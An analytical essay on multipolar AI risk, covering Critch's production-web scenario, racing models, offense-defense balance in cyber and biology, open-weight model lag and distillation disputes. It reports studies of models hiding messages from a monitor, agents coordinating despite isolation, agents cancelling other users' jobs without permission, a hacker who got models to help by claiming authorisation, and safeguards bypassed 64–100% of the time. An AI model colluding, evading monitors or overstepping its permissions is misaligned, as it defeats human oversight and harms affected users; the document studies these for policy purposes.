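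Competition could also push AI towards the wrong goals. *Book Review*, a discussion of Drexler's report on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a worry that AI will be better at measurable tasks, such as raising a company's profits, than at vague ones, such as making the company act responsibly. Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), took a world like this to its extreme. In his main story, the "production web", humanity dies out although no single person or machine is responsible:

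1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing companies turn it into management software, and managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through almost every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another. With robots they can build almost anything, and they stop needing anyone outside the group.
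4. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail that would have shown what the companies are doing.
5. People receive a flood of cheap goods. That makes it almost impossible to prove harm in court, and even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the machines are serving humanity or only appeasing it.
6. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

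Critch then changes the details so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate and keep up. In another version, governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries have to follow. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure drives the process, no matter who carries out each step. Making one company's AI safe would therefore not prevent that ending. Critch thinks it is necessary both to make AI systems safe and to weaken the competitive pressure.

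This story directly challenges the idea of distributed checks, since the companies in it are all rivals. They check one another's costs and prices effectively, but none of them gains by protecting the water supply. A second story applies the same reasoning to war. Two countries deter each other with systems that retaliate automatically, and a malfunction in one of the systems starts a war that kills everyone.

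The production web scenario requires several things to go wrong together. One reader of Critch's essay objected that large organisations can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel, so automation might not spread through the economy as completely as the scenario assumes. Governments would also have to miss the danger or fail to act on it, although they regulate companies for much smaller reasons and honest AI advisers could warn them. The scenario explains how people could gradually lose influence more convincingly than it predicts extinction.

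### Does every extra developer make the race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

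A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams lowers *s*, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins carelessly.

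The table uses the model's formulas to calculate the risk of disaster when *e* is 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams a weak team is less likely to win. Real AI companies are probably closest to the bottom row, since they can test one another's released models but not their secret ones.

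The model assumes that the first AI determines the outcome, so nobody is left to expose or resist it, which is the check that supporters of a multipolar world care about most. The result is therefore a warning about how the world might arrive at several powerful systems, but it is little evidence of whether those systems would restrain one another. If three developers finished within weeks of each other and none could dominate, losing the race would also matter less, and they would have less reason to neglect safety.

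Hadshar and Davidson add that competition sometimes raises standards. Companies may examine one another's products for flaws and publish safety research to look responsible, and customers may prefer a safer system if they can recognise one. Regulation could also stop companies from cutting corners without merging them into one.

### Independence, collusion and a runaway lead

Whether rival AI systems would restrain a dangerous one depends mainly on whether they fail independently, whether they can collude, whether attack has the advantage over defence, and whether one system can become far more capable than the others.

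Outsiders cannot easily tell whether AI systems are independent of one another. If several products run on the same underlying model, one unusual situation can mislead all of them at once. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that this can look just like real agreement, because every system gives the same confident answer. Products from different developers have the same problem if the developers train on much the same text or on one another's outputs.

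But even a trivial difference between agents can help. In an experiment described in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between two resources. When every agent in a group saw the same random number, 160 of 216 requests went to the first resource. When each agent saw a different number, 158 did, but the requests within groups varied enough for nine of the 24 groups to finish all their jobs.

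The differences that keep AI systems from making the same mistake can also keep them from acting together when they need to. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model on the American convention for making way for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian one. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training.

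AI systems may collude even when they have different owners. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices in response to market conditions and competitors. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, profit margins then rose by 28% in markets with two stations, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other. Hammond and colleagues also describe a test in which researchers asked one model to hide a message for another in ordinary text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 could not do it. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that many AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had coordinated.

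If attack is more effective than defence, other AI systems may be unable to prevent harm even when they are honest and monitoring for threats. For example, once one model has helped someone release a virus, a hundred well-behaved models cannot recall it. A single dangerous system matters much less where defenders can block or quickly repair most damage.

A balance also fails if one developer gets far ahead of the others, which could happen once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could make this very unlikely by supervising how the leading project trains and uses its models, and by requiring it to sell cheap access to systems nearly as good as its best. Governments could also make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing as its best one. But the balance among developers would then depend on a government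 strong enough to enforce these rules on the most powerful company in the world, and that government would itself need checks.

### Do AI agents in groups notice problems and act?

Even honest, independent systems are no use as checks if each leaves the problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens. The study compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so the result shows which one they favoured.

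Claude Mythos Preview was the most capable model in the study. When a team of its agents wrote the software, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than when a single agent wrote it. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and no more than about 5 for the two least capable. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, though. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

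The researchers attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group assume that someone else will deal with a problem. Teams tested the finished software less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although the link was weaker on the news task.

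Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. The best results came from combining a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole product and had permission to change any part of it.

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each agent served a different user, which is closer to a world of many owners. Across 77 scenarios, it compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share that did anything fell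 from 82% to 25% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

Models also differed in how often their agents interfered with other users' jobs. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank these jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while those running on Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, though that may not have helped the users whose jobs were affected. If both kinds of agent shared one system, those that didn't interfere might lose out to those that did.

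These experiments are only indirect evidence about rival companies. Neither included a dangerous system for the others to catch. Every team in the first ran on one model, and the same seems to be true of the second, so the agents probably shared blind spots that a differently trained model might not have. Competitors also have a motive that teammates lack, since exposing a rival's faulty product can win customers. But rival companies see very little of each other's systems, while the programmers in the sepsis teams could open all of one another's files. Competitors also sometimes do better by leaving each other alone, as the petrol stations show. We can't predict from these experiments how often a world of rivals would stop a dangerous system, but they are a good reason not to assume that every additional system adds a check.

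The remedies are more encouraging, because they did not always require putting one agent in charge. Paliskara and colleagues also simulated a fully booked clinic, where each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment. They told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Claude Opus 5, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Common rules can evidently replace a central authority in part. But the researchers wrote the clinic's rules and gave them to every agent, while rival companies and governments would have to agree on rules and then find a way to tell whether everyone was following them.

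## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

If attackers and defenders can get the same models, the effect of wide access depends on who gains more from them. The most developed case that defenders gain more is defensive acceleration (d/acc), which Vitalik Buterin proposed in a 2023 essay and developed in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He wants people to build protective technologies that need no central authority, because he does not assume that defence will win by itself.

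### What d/acc would speed up

Buterin divides defence into four fields. He separates cyber defence from information defence by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

| Field | What people need protection from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Solar panels and batteries, satellite internet |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, cheap tests, vaccines that local laboratories can make |
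| Cyber | Break-ins and theft, where the attacker is obvious | Hardened operating systems, programs that run in isolation, replacements for passwords |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who is attacking | Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users across the political spectrum approve them |

Buterin wants these defences decentralised because he thinks freedom depends on easy defence. Small communities can stay independent if they are easy to defend, as the Swiss did in their mountains. When attacking is easy, somebody can offer to protect everyone and then stay in charge permanently. He also argues that central authorities make mistakes that affect everyone at once, and gives the example of the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He mentions wearable surveillance tags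 like those in Bostrom's panopticon as an extreme case of what he wants to avoid.

But d/acc does not call for publishing every model. Buterin also criticises people who want to decentralise AI without strengthening defences. He argues that in a world that favours attackers, their approach leaves a constant risk of catastrophe or of a takeover by a self-appointed protector.

The objection he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who pointed out that good defences might take decades to build while dangerous AI might be only a few years away. He replied that he could accept two kinds of restriction. The first is legal liability, mainly for people who use AI, but also for the companies that host or develop it, which have more money and a lot of control. He also suggested making the owners of computers or laboratory equipment liable if an AI hijacks their machines to cause a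 catastrophe, so that they have a strong reason to secure them.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer hardware, would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could exempt its own army. This is still central control, since any one of the three bodies could stop industrial AI everywhere, though none could stop only its rivals.

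Buterin calls both measures temporary stopgaps because he expects laptops to match what supercomputers could do about five years earlier. He also favors AI tools that people steer closely over AI that acts by itself. In February 2026, he warned against lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*.

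### When does publishing knowledge help defenders?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) offers a framework for comparing how much attackers and defenders gain from a publication. Attackers gain more if they would not have got the knowledge anyway and have the skill to use it. Defenders gain more if publication leads many more people to look for a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to spread.

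Publishing a flaw in a web browser is likely to help defenders. Criminals may already know about the flaw, the browser's developer can often write a fix within days, and most copies of the browser will install it automatically. Publishing a way to make a flu virus more contagious is likely to help attackers, because few of them could have worked it out themselves, there may be no vaccine against the new strain, and any vaccine would have to reach billions of people. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the lessons of computer security apply to their own field.

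### What happens when both sides get stronger?

Wide access to AI increases what both attackers and defenders can do. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies this kind of change using simple models of ground invasions and software attacks. In both models, growing investment by the two sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, an invader can look for an unguarded stretch of border when armies are small, but not once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border.

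A small calculation shows how this could happen with software. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently have probability *p* of finding any particular one. The attacker can use any flaw that he finds and the defender misses. The probability of this is *p*(1 − *p*) for each flaw, so the chance that he has at least one to use is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))²⁰.

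| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

If AI raises both sides from 1% to 50%, the attacker gains enormously, but if it then raises both to 99.9%, the defender does. Equal access to the same model can therefore help attackers for a while and defenders afterwards, and people who disagree about openness may be thinking of different stages.

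The calculation assumes that the number of flaws stays fixed and that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. But new versions of a program introduce new flaws, and so do some fixes. Some attacks also need several flaws at once, which helps the defender.

### Firefox and the end of the bug supply

Mozilla has some of the best evidence that defenders can reach the bottom of that table. In early 2026 it searched the code of its Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes. It then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and in April it released fixes for 271 more flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says a single flaw of this sort would have been a red alert in 2025.

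Mozilla argues that making software flaws easier to find should help defenders in the long run. Until now, a skilled attacker could spend months looking for one flaw, while the defender had to find them all and couldn't search everywhere that thoroughly. If a model makes every search easy, the attacker's advantage shrinks. Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that people could discover and the model could not. The model had also found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests that stronger models won't keep finding new kinds forever. Mozilla concludes that the flaws are finite and that defenders can finally find them all.

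That is a prediction, since 271 counts only the flaws found and nobody knows how many are left. Mozilla says its optimism depends on people still being able to understand the code. If AI writes software too complicated for people to follow, new flaws could appear as fast as models find existing ones.

The Firefox result also isn't evidence for wide access. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* points out that only a handful of organisations could use Mythos Preview at the time. Mozilla fixed the flaws before most attackers had a comparable model. The case for wider access has to rest on the many smaller software projects that nobody would think to put on a list of chosen defenders. Their maintainers can already get some help from models that anyone can download. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, notes that researchers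 are getting better at finding flaws with open-weight models, even though these are weaker than frontier models.

A more ambitious defence is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Buterin wrote about it in May 2026, and Kumar's *AI + Formal Verification* summarises his view that AI could let programmers write very fast code and prove it correct. Buterin sees the attackers' present advantage as temporary, according to an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He would keep the critical core of a system small and verify it, and run everything else in isolation with few permissions. A proof can't help if the specification is wrong, but it can rule out whole classes of flaws at once.

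### Organisations that do not patch

A fix protects only the people who install it. In the calculation above, suppose both sides find 99% of the flaws, but a company has installed only half of the fixes. The attacker is then almost certain to have a way in, although the software's developer has done nearly everything right.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most companies, unlike Google, are "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

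Companies have often escaped attack despite such neglect, because there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them. If an attack takes $10,000 worth of skilled labour and brings in $2,000 on average, a rational criminal won't bother. If AI reduces the cost to $100, the same company becomes worth attacking, even though its defences are no worse. Murphy and Stone expect many companies to invest in security only after they have suffered serious damage. Companies also have less reason to prevent attacks because part of the harm falls on customers whose data is stolen.

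Uren describes an attacker who fits this prediction. A young man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He carelessly edited his CV on a server he had hacked, which gave investigators his full name. His prompts were often vague, and the models worked out what to do. He told them that he had permission to test the companies' security, and they flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks the attacker could now do much the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, running on his own machine.

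Uren concludes that governments should spend less effort on restricting models and more on securing systems. That is convincing for this kind of hacking, because anyone can already download a model that is good enough to do it. It is less convincing for a model that can break into a well-defended network, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the British test. If slow organisations need years to improve their security, delaying the spread of such a model is more valuable to them.

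AI can also shorten the time defenders have to install fixes. When a developer releases a fix, attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. The faster a model can do this, the more dangerous a two-week delay in updating becomes. When leading developers get better at finding flaws, slow organisations can therefore be worse off for a time, because attackers can use each fix those organisations haven't installed to work out how to attack them.

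The easiest remedy is to let another company handle security. Murphy and Stone point out that companies that use Google's infrastructure, for example, benefit somewhat from Google's security spending. But this makes many organisations dependent on a few very large suppliers, which is the kind of central protection that Buterin wants to avoid. Automatic updates for software that runs on an organisation's own machines would be closer to d/acc, though the organisation would still have to trust whoever sends them.

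### Why there is no single answer for cyber

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that computer attack has the advantage over defence and nine that it doesn't, along with 48 other claims about cyber conflict. He then considered how AI might change each one and identified 44 likely effects. He concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. AI will improve some things for defenders, make others worse and leave some unchanged.

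Some of the arguments on his list show why. Attackers need only one success and can choose their targets and timing, a freedom that becomes more useful with an AI that can probe thousands of companies at once. But defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens inside them, and an AI that can monitor them around the clock makes that advantage more useful too.

Lohn also lists reliability as an advantage for attackers, because they need it less than defenders do. A criminal whose AI fails nine times out of ten can try again, but a hospital can't use a defensive AI that shuts down its patient records one time in ten. Unreliable AI therefore tends to help attackers first, and defenders catch up as it becomes more reliable. This is a second reason, besides the number of flaws, to expect the balance to shift toward defenders over time.

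### Can defenders keep up with a pandemic?

Amodei argues that an attack with a virus could be quick while vaccines take years, and he is broadly right about vaccines. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, and much of the world waited far longer. Better AI might speed up design further, but trials, manufacturing and the delivery of billions of doses would still take time.

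Attackers also have physical work to do, and the trials with novices suggest that it is hard. But an attacker has to succeed in only one laboratory, while defenders have to protect whole populations.

The argument is weaker against defences that don't depend on knowing the virus in advance. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which air filters already slow the spread everywhere, and pocket air testers get a software update within about a day of scientists identifying the virus's sequence. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends within two months, without compulsory measures and before most people have needed a vaccine.

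As a rough illustration, suppose each infected person infects three others, filtered air halves the spread, and 60% of people take precautions that prevent 70% of the infections they would otherwise cause. Each case then leads to 3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87 new cases, so the outbreak shrinks. If the virus is twice as contagious, each case leads to 1.74 new ones, and an outbreak that starts with 100 cases produces about 77,000 new cases in the twelfth round of infections. Early detection would still help. If each case leads to three others, detecting the outbreak three rounds sooner means detecting it with 1/27 as many new cases.

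These figures are invented, and an attacker could choose a pathogen that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill, or release it in several cities at once. Still, Amodei's comparison of a quick attack with a slow vaccine leaves out defences that could work from the first day.

People have to install most of these defenses before an attack. Buterin gave his scenario until 2042, and models may give attackers serious help long before that. Wide access to AI also does little to speed up work such as putting filters in schools, because the main obstacles are money, construction and political will. In software, by contrast, the same model that finds a flaw can often help repair it the same day. Governments could restrict AI's most dangerous biological abilities while paying for air filters, which don't depend on open access to those abilities.

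Nor can strong defences in one field make up for weak ones in another. A perfectly secure phone is no protection against a virus.

### Do more eyes make a model safer?

Supporters of open weights often borrow an argument from open-source software, whose code anyone can read. If enough people look at a program, somebody will notice its flaws, and then everyone can use the fix.

Even for software, this is only partly true. Firefox's code had been public for more than two decades before AI found those 271 flaws. Murphy and Stone report that Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used open-source database program. Skilled attention had been scarce, and AI can supply a lot of it.

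Wide access to weak AI models may have burdened some defenders before stronger models began to help them. Willison (2026), in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, quotes Mozilla's account of how AI-written bug reports used to waste developers' time. Anyone could produce a plausible report with one prompt, but a maintainer needed much longer to discover that it was wrong. The reports then became very good within a few months.

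A more important problem with the analogy is that some users of an AI model may not want its flaws fixed. If outsiders find a flaw in a browser, its users want the repair because the flaw endangers them. The same is true if outsiders find that an open-weight model gives bad medical advice or contains a hidden instruction that harms its users. But if they discover that the model can help somebody make a weapon, a person who wants the weapon has every reason to keep the old copy, and the developer can't recall it.

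Having more people examine a model therefore helps protect its users from the model, but does little to stop those users from harming others. It can still reduce that harm indirectly if people use the model to find and fix the weaknesses an attacker could exploit. This works well for Firefox, much less well for a factory with 20-year-old computers, and hardly at all for the human body.

### The balance now and later

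The table gives a rough judgement of who would benefit from wide access to stronger models, assuming that attackers and defenders get them at the same time.

| | In the next year or two | In the longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Well-maintained software | Could go either way while developers work through the flaws | Probably defenders, if people can still understand or verify the code |
| Organisations slow to patch | Attackers | Still attackers, unless updates become automatic or the old systems disappear |
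| Contagious pathogens | Attackers, if models can supply the skill they lack | Depends on how many filters, tests and masks are in place |
| Scams and propaganda | Probably attackers, since a convincing lie is cheap to produce | Unclear, because people often disagree about what counts as an attack |

The second row deserves more weight than arguments about openness usually give it, because hospitals, water companies and local governments often belong in it. The third row is the least certain but has the highest stakes.

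However, a developer can't choose a separate release date for each row unless it can separate the model's abilities. A date that gives browser developers enough time may be too early for a hospital that takes months to install an update, and much too early for pandemic defences that nobody has started to build.

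## How long can a capability be kept restricted?

A developer that keeps a model closed can restrict a dangerous capability only until someone else releases an open-weight model that has it. By most measurements from 2026, that took two to seven months.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by combining many tests into one score and finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December with an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

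Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a longer lag in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart caution in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

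The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in the summer. AISI's results are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI's are in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Measured by | When | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag |
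|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Cyber | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Several | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

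Much of the difference between the last two rows may come from when the lags were measured. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Epoch AI took its measurement before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. The older Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no better open model had followed, the general lag would have been almost six months by mid-October, close to the figure for cyber.

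The closed models had also made an unusual leap in cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend, which left open developers much further behind. But open models don't always lag more in cybersecurity than in other subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cybersecurity.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cites a different index from the one Raschka used, and on Willison's the new Kimi beat Fable 5.1 and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model for a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so public tests may understate the lag.

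All these figures compare open models with closed ones that outsiders could test. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model three months behind the company's products is six months behind its best system. The longer figure better measures the company's power, but it overstates the time defenders have, because they can hardly prepare for a capability nobody has told them about.

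### What shortens the lag

The main cause is that any given level of ability gets cheaper to reach. Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that training the best model in the world costs more each year, while matching last year's best model costs less. Suppose a capability first costs $1 billion to train, and the cost falls by two thirds every year. After four years it costs about $12 million, which thousands of organisations could pay. Running models gets cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

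When a developer publishes its methods, others don't have to find out for themselves what works. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could be much better at mathematics and programming if it reasoned at length before answering, but explained little about how it trained the model. DeepSeek matched the result 130 days later with R1, and published the weights and a paper on its method, so every other developer could try the same method.

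Developers may be able to catch up by further training a base model they already have. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, which was two months older. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company attributes all of the improvement to further training, in which the model mostly practiced in artificial environments and was rewarded for success. A government that watched only for very large new training runs could therefore miss a dangerous new skill.

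Anyone who stole a model's weights would no longer lag behind its developer. Everyone else would lag as far behind as before unless the thief published the weights, so defenders might believe they had months left when one attacker already had the model.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation gives a company worked examples that would otherwise take a lot of computing or expert labour to produce. Amodei argues in his July statement for Anthropic that it lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chip supply would ordinarily allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the US frontier but not level with it. In February 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

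DeepSeek had already denied a similar charge. During *Nature*'s 2025 review of DeepSeek's R1 paper, the company said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some text written by other companies' AI, as is true of most recent models. Z.AI likewise credits its own training for GLM-5.3.

These accounts are hard to check against each other. Anthropic can see who collected its models' answers, but not how much those answers improved the finished product. The Chinese developers know what they trained on but have not published the data. Stopping distillation could lengthen the lag considerably if distillation accounts for most of the catching up, but would gain defenders very little time if it mainly saves the developers some money.

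### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner, a policy researcher and former board member of OpenAI, accepts most of the case for restricting access but rejects the conclusion that only lasting nonproliferation can help.

Toner's reason is that the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling. Limits on huge computing clusters can slow the frontier, which always needs the largest clusters. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with, say, an attack on a power grid, and every year it takes less equipment to build or run one. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants but would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become steadily more intrusive and less effective. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the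 Knight First Amendment Institute, add that even the real nuclear regime took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although it had a physical bottleneck to work with.

Toner would treat the lag as an adaptation buffer, or time to prepare, because people already know what attackers will soon be able to do. Besides software repairs, the preparations she suggests include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how an economy would recover from a large cyberattack, screening DNA orders, stockpiling masks and detecting outbreaks earlier. Many of these measures don't require AI.

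She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of a capability, and she approves of the current practice of keeping new frontier models closed at first. The other is to forecast capabilities better, so that preparation can start earlier. In her view, the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had begun by early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were close to providing this help. That buffer has lasted well over a year and a half, much longer than the lag between any two models.

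Toner admits her strategy could fail. Progress might be so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### Adapting to what has already spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Adaptation assumes the capability has already spread, whereas restricting access changes how far it spreads. The paper considers adaptation increasingly necessary as the number of developers grows.

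Bernardi and colleagues' framework follows the path from a capability to its consequences. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it so that the attempt does no damage, or remedy the damage afterwards. For example, police can help avoid ransom attacks on a hospital's computers by making the crime riskier. The hospital can defend itself by separating its networks so that one stolen password does not open everything. It can also keep offline copies of patient records, a remedy that works even if the other two measures fail. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses the risk, chooses responses, carries them out and starts again as the technology changes.

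People arguing about open weights give remedies little attention, although preparing them doesn't require predicting which model an attacker will use. Remedies can reverse some harms, such as the loss of hospital records that were backed up, but not deaths from a pandemic.

### What are a few months worth?

Supporters of restriction can reply that a temporary delay can still be valuable, and that a short delay is a reason to seek a longer one. How much a delay helps depends on how quickly defenders remove weaknesses during it. Suppose the number of remaining weaknesses halves at regular intervals. The table uses invented rates to show what share would remain when attackers get the capability.

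| Time to halve the remaining weaknesses | After 3 months | After 7 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 13% | 1% | Almost none |
| Six months | 71% | 45% | 6% |
| Three years | 94% | 87% | 63% |
| Nobody acts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going from three months to seven helps most in the second row, where defenders work at a moderate pace. In the third row, most of the work is still unfinished even after two years. A few months can therefore help a lot with widely used software, but they help little with air filters that nobody has ordered.

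In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skill, only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late September, defenders had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 had brought comparable skill to anyone who could run it. In the researchers' simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

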